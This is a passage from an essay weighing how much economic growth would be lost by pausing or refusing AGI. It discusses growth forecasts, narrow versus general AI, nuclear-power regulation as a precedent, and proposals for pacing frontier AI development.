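Besiroglu thinks the assembly line analogy is too rigid, because plentiful AI workers can partly make up for scarce human ones. He estimates that if AI could do three-quarters of all tasks, having ten times as many digital workers would add as much as doubling every human input. He also argues that investors would try hardest to automate whatever was still expensive. Clancy replies that investors have always done this, and growth has stayed at 2%.

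Besiroglu answers by pointing to generality. Engineers used to design a new machine for each task and then rearrange the factory around it. An AI that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. This is probably the best economic reason to think narrow AI can't substitute for AGI, since firms would have to build and install narrow systems one task at a time.

Growth could be rapid well before full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, even though displaced workers never move to other tasks. But automation is still increasing at that point in the model, and growth might slow again if automation stopped there.

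Most economists expect much less. Those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* point out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The experts in that study expected American growth of only about 4% a year even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

### Twenty years with and without AGI

The growth lost by refusing AGI depends on which of these forecasts is right. Suppose, for illustration, that growth is 2% a year without much help from AI, 3% with good narrow AI, and 20% with AGI.

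| Growth path | Output after 20 years | Years to reach 38 times today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 1.5 times today's | 184 |
| 3% throughout | 1.8 times today's | 123 |
| 3% for ten years, then 20% | 8 times today's | 28 |
| 20% throughout | 38 times today's | 20 |

After 20 years, the country that waited a decade for AGI is less than a quarter as rich as the one that didn't wait. This gap makes the delay look worse than it is, because by then the two countries are growing at the same rate and the one that waited is only about eight years behind.

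The country that permanently refuses AGI falls further behind every year. Its neighbour is 21 times richer after 20 years and about 450 times richer after 40. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause, though a pause would also lead to deaths if AGI would have cured fatal diseases sooner.

If growth with AGI is 4% instead of 20%, a country that never builds it has about four-fifths of the output of a neighbour that does after 20 years. Many people would accept that loss for a modest gain in safety. An opponent of AGI who doubts that it will transform everything has much less to give up, though opponents and supporters often both assume that it will.

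### Measured effects so far

AI does not yet account for most growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, or three to four months of ordinary growth. The building boom is one of the largest in American peacetime history, but most of the money is spent on imports.

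Even these figures mainly measure the cost of building AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. Furman calls the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

Programmers should be among the first to show such gains, and two studies from 2026 measured their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo didn't rise.

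MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't keep up. The first two numbers fit Clancy's assembly line. If writing code was about 36% of the work behind a release, and people did the other 64% at the old pace, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%.

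The results don't show how much AGI would add, since an AI that could also plan, test and sell the software would remove those bottlenecks. They do suggest that the present gains from AI are small partly because firms haven't reorganised around it. The writer Sebastian Mallaby likewise told the economics commentator James Pethokoukis in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that AI models are improving extremely fast, but that companies will need a while to redesign whole departments around them.

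### Freezing AI at its present level

If companies are so far behind the technology, they could keep benefiting from existing models for years after developers stopped making better ones. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us*, Guthmann (2026) asks how much growth people would lose if the largest training runs ended but everyone could still adapt and use current models. Guthmann had not seen a good analysis of this question.

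Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that AI frozen at its present level would still change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice as fast as in the previous two decades, and economists attribute much of the speed-up to computers and the internet. If existing AI added one percentage point to annual growth for 20 years, people would be about 22% richer than without it.

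The commenter on Barnett's essay who predicted growth above 5% a year was more optimistic. They thought that current AI is already clever enough for a good deal of manual work, and that the remaining problems are ordinary engineering, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. A pause might even help manufacturers decide which robots to produce, because they have a reason to wait when they expect next year's AI to be much better.

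The reader expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. Barnett was "pretty confident" they wouldn't in either case. Even if the reader's prediction came true, it wouldn't justify the growth forecast. Suppose manual workers earn 30% of national income. Robots that did a tenth of their work at no cost would release labour worth about 3% of output, which adds less than one percentage point to growth each year over four years. Growth above 5% would require robots to keep replacing workers much faster than that.

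Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) argues that a pause would slow robotics only a little, because AI training would stop competing with it for resources. Barnett expects chip limits to hurt robot makers too, though he concedes that their shortage of data is worse than their shortage of computing power.

The effect on robotics depends on how governments enforce the pause. If they banned only the largest training runs, AI companies would have chips to spare, and robot makers could probably rent them more cheaply. If governments limited chip production instead, robot makers would pay more for chips. An opponent of AGI who wants growth therefore has a reason to prefer limits on training runs, provided inspectors can enforce them.

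Investors would probably lose money under either kind of limit. Bayesian Investor estimates that a pause would reduce the S&P 500 by about 28%, and that shares in some groups of AI companies would fall by more than twice as much. But share prices reflect expected future profits, so a 28% fall doesn't mean that the US would produce 28% less.

### Tools without autonomy

Some opponents of AGI want AI to keep improving as long as it remains a tool. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of the online essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre proposes a way to tell tools from AGI. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system.

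He worries least about AI with only one of these properties. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but narrow, a small language model, which is general but weak, and AlphaGo, which plays Go extremely well but does nothing else. He would allow systems with two of the properties under careful management and ban those that fully combine all three. Caps on computing power would help enforce the ban.

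Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" without AGI, because the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers whom AI can help instead of replacing. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this a real downside. He also expects tool AI to displace a great many workers over a number of years, which suggests he thinks its economic effects would be substantial.

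A model from the research organisation RAND gives a much lower estimate. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, ran a thousand simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. Growth averages 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with AI tools and 5.8% with autonomous agents that can replace workers and copy themselves. By 2045, the economy with agents is on average about 3.6 times as large as the one with tools.

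That average is misleading because a few simulations with enormous growth raise it. Median growth with agents is 4.6% a year, which makes the economy about 1.7 times as large as it would be with tools alone. In about 2% of the simulations, the economy grows faster with tools alone because computing power is scarce and the agents are inefficient.

The figure for tools is low largely because of how Sytsma built the model. In the model, tools raise output only by making each researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. If a tool let a nurse see twice as many patients, the model wouldn't count the gain. The figure for agents is generous because Sytsma assumes that they are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. Sytsma presents the two cases as extremes, not predictions.

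By a simple calculation, if people have to keep half of every job, tools can at most double output per worker, which adds 3.5% a year if it happens over 20 years. If people keep only a tenth, the limit is a tenfold increase, or 12% a year over the same period. So a rule that AI must remain a tool doesn't necessarily prevent very fast growth. But a manager who spends a few minutes approving what an AI did all day may not understand what they are approving, and then the AI is not really a tool.

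Companies would also have a financial reason to remove the manager. Sytsma mentions the writer Gwern's argument that AI agents inherently outperform AI tools. Barnett and his Mechanize colleagues say something similar about full automation. Aguirre's line would therefore need enforcement even if most of the benefits were available without crossing it.

### Hurricanes, proteins and proofs

Weather forecasting shows how much a narrow AI system can do, even one that can't write an email or plan a robbery. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to the news agency AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that by early September the model had predicted the paths of the season's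 storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

Narrow systems can also take little computing power to train. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Companies train their largest general models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips. A cap on computing power could block those clusters and still allow hundreds of projects like AlphaFold.

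However, general models now lead in mathematics. In July 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later, general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

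Protein design is somewhere in between. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) showed that its general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result is evidence for using general and specialised models together.

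Narrow AI seems to do best when a field has plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Meteorologists, for example, have decades of weather records and find out within days whether a forecast was right. But a mathematician may need a method from a distant field, without knowing in advance which one. Much research is more like mathematics, so giving up general models would probably slow science more than the success of the hurricane model suggests.

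The models that prove theorems also show a weakness in Aguirre's line. A model that answers one question and stops is general and highly intelligent but has little autonomy, so it has only two of the three properties. A programmer can add autonomy by giving the same model a goal, access to a computer and permission to continue until it finishes, and companies already sell such agents. Controlling autonomy therefore means controlling how customers use a model, which is much harder than counting the chips that trained it.

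Narrow systems may also depend on research into general ones. In a 2026 argument on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, one commenter claimed that AlphaFold would not exist if people had sharply slowed AI development ten years earlier. Another replied that AlphaFold is narrow, so people worried about superintelligence had no reason to stop it. The first commenter answered that AlphaFold uses artificial neural networks, the same basic method as general AI, and that the slowdown would have stopped it too.

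AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input are relevant to each other. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a design based on attention. They developed it to translate languages, and general chatbots now use it. A ban on neural network research in 2016 would probably have prevented AlphaFold 2, while a cap on the size of training runs would have allowed it. It is harder to know which future narrow systems would need discoveries that researchers can make only with larger models.

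### AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a slowdown with far more growth than Aguirre's. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Plan A, AI improves until the mid-2030s, when it matches top human experts at almost everything, and then pauses. Each country can check on the others, and they limit how fast anyone adds computing power and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by the Bayesian Investor blogger, reports that combined production of computing power and robots may grow at most fourfold each year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots, and a permit for each costs around $200,000.

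Even with these limits, the economy would grow at a rate no country has ever approached. Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33, with a ceiling of one doubling a year. The review's figure is a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would multiply output about 60 times in seven years. An economy growing at 2% a year would take about two centuries to do the same. The blogger finds this too high and guesses 30% to 60%, which would multiply output 6 to 27 times over the same seven years.

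In this future, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a dividend the government pays every citizen. Kokotajlo expects them to be materially very comfortable and the social changes to be bewildering. He still puts the chance of a total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

Plan A separates AGI from superintelligence. It doesn't show that people can have such growth without AGI, because an AI that matches top experts at almost everything is AGI. Someone who fears only superintelligence could accept the plan and lose very little growth, but someone who thinks AGI itself is too dangerous would have to reject it. For people who want to stop earlier, *AI 2040* also describes Plan S, a nearly complete pause with no fixed end. The review predicts much slower growth under Plan S.

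One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought better algorithms would make even Plan A's limits ineffective, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also have an economic cost, because the makers of weather and protein models learn from the same published research.

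Pethokoukis accepts that superintelligence may arrive soon, but he finds it absurd that an economy could grow by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, with employment falling to 12%. (His figures differ from those in the interview and the review.) He thinks physical limits and public anger would stop such growth long before 2037.

If he is right about the physical limits, they would also slow growth in a world that built AGI as fast as possible, so refusing AGI would mean giving up less than Barnett thinks. A sceptic can accept Plan A's ceiling for a similar reason, since a rule against doubling the economy more than once a year would not slow growth if the economy was never going to double that fast. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten accepted the ceiling on these grounds, at least in theory.

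Angry voters, however, may not distinguish AGI from the technologies that are supposed to replace its benefits. Pethokoukis's example of a backlash is a new Rhode Island law that protects jobs by regulating self-checkout machines.

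## Can politics restrict one technology without restricting the rest?

Some people say that politics can't restrict AGI without also restricting other technologies. They fear results like Rhode Island's rules on self-checkout machines, which won't delay superintelligence. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, set out their reasoning as a theory he called the Dial of Progress.

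According to this theory, public debate can only loosen or tighten the rules for all technologies at once. Either builders need fewer permissions for flats, power stations, medicines and AI, or more officials, neighbours and courts gain a veto over all of them. Suppose a scientist tells a legislature that AGI needs a stricter licence and reactors a simpler one. If the theory is right, the legislators hear only that technology is dangerous, and a few years later both licences are harder to get.

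Someone who believes this can accept that AGI might kill everyone and that an exception for it would be justified in principle. They would still avoid arguing for the exception in public, because the argument would do harm in housing and energy. They would also expect AI rules to protect established companies and restrict ordinary uses while the dangerous research continues. They could then only try to persuade officials and companies in private.

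### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

Mowshowitz admired both Cowen, the economist who helped start progress studies, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and he proposed the theory to explain why they had published what he considered such weak arguments about AI. He was guessing at the belief behind their arguments, and what they wrote that year only partly supports his guess.

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, mostly argues that the danger of extinction is imaginary because AI is code that people own and control. He calls the slippery slope an inevitability, but he is discussing rules on what people may say online. He also thinks governments should ban any harmful use of AI that isn't already illegal. Such narrow bans are hard to reconcile with a strict view that politics can't restrict one technology without restricting the rest.

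Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). His October 2023 manifesto comes closer to the dial theory. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage about a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, whose many names include "existential risk", "sustainability" and "de-growth". Andreessen treats worry about AGI and opposition to growth as parts of one movement, but he doesn't say that a narrow exception would be impossible if the danger were real.

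Cowen's position is further from the theory. In The Free Press, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can predict what AI will do and that the calm of recent decades was ending anyway. He wondered whether a civilisation that turned away from more intelligence would have the confidence to survive, which sounds like concern about a general mood. But he also supported work on AI alignment and had funded some of it.

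In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, a June 2023 column, Cowen predicted that talk of extinction would put AI policy in the hands of national security officials, who would speed up AI to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. That would be a failure for the people who signed the warning, but it would not slow down all technology.

### Covid and the single dial

Cowen came closest to stating the theory during the pandemic. In March 2020, the economist Robin Hanson suggested letting small groups of people deliberately catch Covid and then isolate. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because governments can only send the public very blunt messages.

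Mowshowitz thinks that much of the pandemic went this way. One side always wanted more restrictions and the other always wanted normal life back, and neither paid much attention to which measures did the most good with the least burden. But policy became more precise over time, as people worried less about touching surfaces and meeting outdoors and more about especially risky activities such as singing. Mowshowitz credits those who kept arguing for sensible versions of each rule.

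One of his readers blamed the experts for the early confusion. Officials told the public that masks didn't work, when they could have said that hospitals needed the limited supply first. In the reader's view, officials assumed that people could understand only one simple message, and helped make this true by acting on it.

Mowshowitz concludes that the dial partly exists. If he had to choose a setting, he would turn it up about as far as it goes, despite the danger from AI. He thinks people in a prosperous and hopeful society would make better decisions about AI, partly because they would have other things to look forward to. He also suspects that people who believe in the dial have lost so many fights over housing and energy that they now defend AI as their last good chance.

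He offered them several trades. People who fear AGI would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration and medical research, and would concentrate on targeted measures that companies or officials could adopt without a public fight. They might also ask companies to spend as much on safety as on new capabilities, instead of asking them to slow down. In return, believers in the dial would focus on the other fields and stop using arguments they knew were bad. One reader doubted that anyone could guarantee the AGI critics' side of the bargain, because a mass movement against AI might arise whatever the experts wanted.

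Another reader rejected the theory altogether, pointing out that societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping everything else. The reader added that if humans could only turn all technology up or down together, perhaps they should turn it down, since they would have no way to handle increasingly powerful weapons.

Even a partial link between restricting AGI and restricting other technologies could matter, depending on how strong it is. If a campaign against AGI lowered growth in the rest of the economy from 2% a year to 1.9%, people would be about 5% poorer after 50 years than they would otherwise have been. Many people who fear extinction would accept that loss. If the campaign halved growth to 1%, people would be 39% poorer.

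### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear power is the best test of the theory. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, according to Jeffrey Heninger's AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

Regulation made reactors more expensive largely by making them take longer to build. In 1971, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider environmental effects at every stage of licensing. Regulators also issued many new safety rules, some of which applied to half-built plants, so crews had to redo finished work. Construction times rose from about six years to more than ten.

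A utility building a reactor accumulates interest on the money it borrows, but earns nothing until the reactor is running. Suppose the work costs $5 billion, spread evenly over construction, and the interest rate is 10%. The utility owes about $6.1 billion at the end if construction takes five years, and about $8.9 billion if it takes 12.

The rules also had no clear limit on how strict they could become. Regulators required builders to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", and critics argue that this standard gets stricter whenever the industry can afford more protection. Heninger calls this a regulatory ratchet, in which the rules got stricter until new plants were uneconomical.

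Regulation wasn't the only reason utilities stopped ordering reactors. They had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew by less than 3%. They cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1975 to 1978, then ordered none for about 30 years. In 2020, MIT researchers found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was probably a response to regulation, but poor management also contributed.

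In 1977, three years after India's first nuclear test, fear of nuclear weapons led President Carter to halt plans for companies to extract plutonium from used fuel. He also tried to cancel a reactor in Tennessee that would have produced more plutonium than it consumed. Neither decision prevented utilities from building ordinary reactors.

The fear may have mattered more through public opinion, since the movement against reactors grew partly out of earlier campaigns against fallout from bomb tests. This influence is much harder to measure. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, still built more than 50 reactors, which is a reason to doubt that the influence was decisive.

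Building fewer reactors probably led to many deaths. A 2023 paper in *Science* estimated that pollution from American coal plants killed about 43,000 older people a year between 1999 and 2007, when coal supplied roughly half of the country's electricity. If reactors had reached the commission's forecast of 55.8% of electricity by replacing only coal, they would have displaced about 70% of coal power and prevented roughly 30,000 deaths a year. This is a high estimate, because the commission's job included promoting nuclear power and its forecast was probably too optimistic.

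The direct economic cost was smaller. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so making it a quarter cheaper would save them less than 0.5% of GDP. Cheaper electricity might also have supported industries that never developed, and nobody knows how large they would have been.

According to Heninger, the United States built no new nuclear plants from 1978 until 2023 because regulation stifled the industry. Growth continued in other industries, and output per person more than doubled. Someone told in 1978 that no new plants would be built for that long might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger thinks regulation could similarly stifle AI while the rest of the economy grows.

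Heninger was answering people who expect disaster if nobody builds AGI. Alexander had estimated a more than 50% chance that, without AI, people would be dead or in steep decline within a century. Barnett had argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Heninger thinks ordinary regulation could hold AI back for decades, because most research in a field happens in a few cities, and when regulators crush one of these clusters, it rarely moves to another country. He doesn't claim to know what would work for a thousand years, since most of his examples lasted about 50 years.

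People who believe in the dial can cite the same history. The 1971 ruling was about a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, but the law it interpreted applied to every federal agency. Courts later demanded thorough reviews of roads, pipelines and wind farms, and by the 2010s a full review took four and a half years on average. Some other project would probably have led to a similar ruling, but the fight over this plant did help make many other things harder to build.

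Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, and railways and road haulage in 1980, while the rules for nuclear reactors were getting stricter. Politicians were therefore able to loosen restrictions on some technologies and industries while tightening them on nuclear power.

Heninger also notes that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. This is bad for energy but encouraging for people who want to stop AGI, because it suggests that regulation in one leading country can slow research everywhere. Nuclear power is a less reassuring precedent for the economic cost of stopping AGI, because coal and gas could replace it and hardly anyone expected reactors to supply most future growth, as Barnett expects AGI to do.

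### The politics of 2025 and 2026

Recent American politics also gives mixed evidence. In June 2025, California exempted most new housing in its cities from an environmental review law that opponents had long used to block such projects. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener wrote that law and another, which Newsom signed in October, allowing taller apartment buildings near public transport.

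Some funders and campaigners combine these aims too. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, started a $120 million fund in March 2025 to speed up growth and scientific progress. Mowshowitz founded a small nonprofit that campaigns against the Jones Act, a law that makes shipping between American ports expensive.

Voters haven't turned against technology in general either. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while the share who wanted more nuclear power plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. At least 9% of adults must have held both views in 2025, and the true figure is probably much higher. If attitudes to different technologies moved together, people should have turned against both or warmed to both.

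However, people who object to AI for different reasons can support the same policy. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Musicians, unions, state officials, child safety campaigners and people worried about human extinction had all opposed the ban. They agreed that states should be free to regulate AI, but not necessarily on which regulations states should adopt.

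The objections overlap most on data centres. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them, citing jobs, the power of AI's owners and the danger of losing control of AI. Sanders had also campaigned for president on a plan to stop building nuclear plants, so his positions are consistent with the view that support for different technologies rises and falls together. A moratorium would restrict the computing power available for AGI, but also for weather forecasting and hospital records.

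Opposition to data centres can spread to energy projects. In Maryland, residents have opposed a roughly 67-mile power line partly because they think it would mainly serve data centres in Virginia. New lines also carry electricity to homes and factories, and connect wind and solar farms to the grid.

AI can help other technologies politically as well. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. Demand from AI companies has made nuclear power more attractive to politicians of both parties. Some of that support might disappear if governments stopped the largest AI projects, so restricting only AI could still weaken nuclear power.

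AI had become a prominent issue by the midterm elections of November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. An October poll by AP-NORC found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. But Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also said that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

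Politicians who won office by campaigning against high electricity bills have little reason to write laws that target only superintelligence. They might limit data centres, protect particular jobs and regulate children's chatbots while doing little about AGI. People who doubt that politics can restrict one technology alone would expect AI regulation like this, but it wouldn't necessarily slow housing or medicine.

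Lawmakers could still regulate the most powerful AI models separately from everyday AI uses. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's proposal that federal safety rules for the most powerful models set a minimum that states could exceed. He is more willing to let federal law override the states on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels. Companies would then face fewer conflicting rules on everyday products, while strong limits would remain on the systems he fears.

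### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also impose a narrow restriction on itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

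Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining and not to all research and development. Customers kept access to existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work.

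Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use the improved ones when pretraining begins.

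Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

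*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a version of the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits have modest effects because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't.

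These restrictions would do little economic damage. If AGI raised growth from 2% to 20% a year, a three-day delay would leave people about 0.1% poorer at any later date, and a 126-day delay about 5% poorer. But the restrictions would add little safety. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

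Lifland and his colleagues think making superintelligence safe will take many years, so they want a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Such a slowdown would require governments to inspect companies and control chips, which would affect other industries far more than Anthropic's delay does. A restriction can therefore have little effect on other industries partly because it is too weak to achieve its supporters' goals.

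### Keeping a restriction narrow

Voluntary delays are also weak because companies can end them whenever they like. After earlier changes of pace at AI companies, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A law could provide such pacing, but it would also need features that stop its restrictions from spreading to other fields.

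It is easier to restrict one technology without restricting others when the rule defines precisely what it covers. California's 2025 AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a hospital or a weather service can easily tell that its own small models are exempt. A vague rule can restrict more than intended. In 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted about half of them after scientists complained that it included ordinary research.

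But a precise limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, lawmakers would have to lower the limit about eightyfold after four years to keep covering equally capable models. The lower limit would also cover many more ordinary projects.

A trigger based on what a model can do would avoid this problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified capability level. But people can disagree about whether a model has reached that level, and a company has a reason to say it hasn't. For now, Lifland prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research over approvals based on capability thresholds.

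In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing "automated AI development". A rule aimed at AI systems that do AI research would exempt nearly everything that doctors, engineers and robot makers use AI for, though inspectors would need access to the companies' internal work to enforce it.

An expiry date can also help. In July 1974, biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The government later relaxed these rules as experience showed the experiments were safer than many had feared. By 1978, scientists had used the method to produce human insulin.

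California's restriction on nuclear power has lasted far longer. In 1976, the state banned new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The federal government still had not done so by 2025. The prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would also last until its conditions are met, which might never happen.

For people who fear extinction, a restriction that ends when a condition is met is better than one that ends on a set date, because the date might arrive before anyone has solved the problem. Legislators could compromise by making a restriction expire unless they vote to renew it. They would then have to review the evidence every few years, though they might renew the restriction out of habit or let it lapse under pressure from companies.

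A separate regulator is more controversial. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Airline deregulation supports Kahn's point. Until 1978, one federal board controlled fares and routes while a different agency handled safety. This separation let Congress phase out the board's powers without weakening safety regulation. Over the following decades, fares fell by more than a third after inflation, and flying became much safer.

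But a separate regulator can still do great harm within its own field. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to concentrate on safety. Congress waited until 2024 to tell the new commission to avoid needlessly limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. The public would blame the commission for an accident at a reactor it had approved, but not for deaths from coal plants that kept running because it had approved so few reactors. An AGI regulator would have a similar reason to refuse permission. That might suit people who want AGI stopped, provided the regulator had no power over medical software or factory robots.
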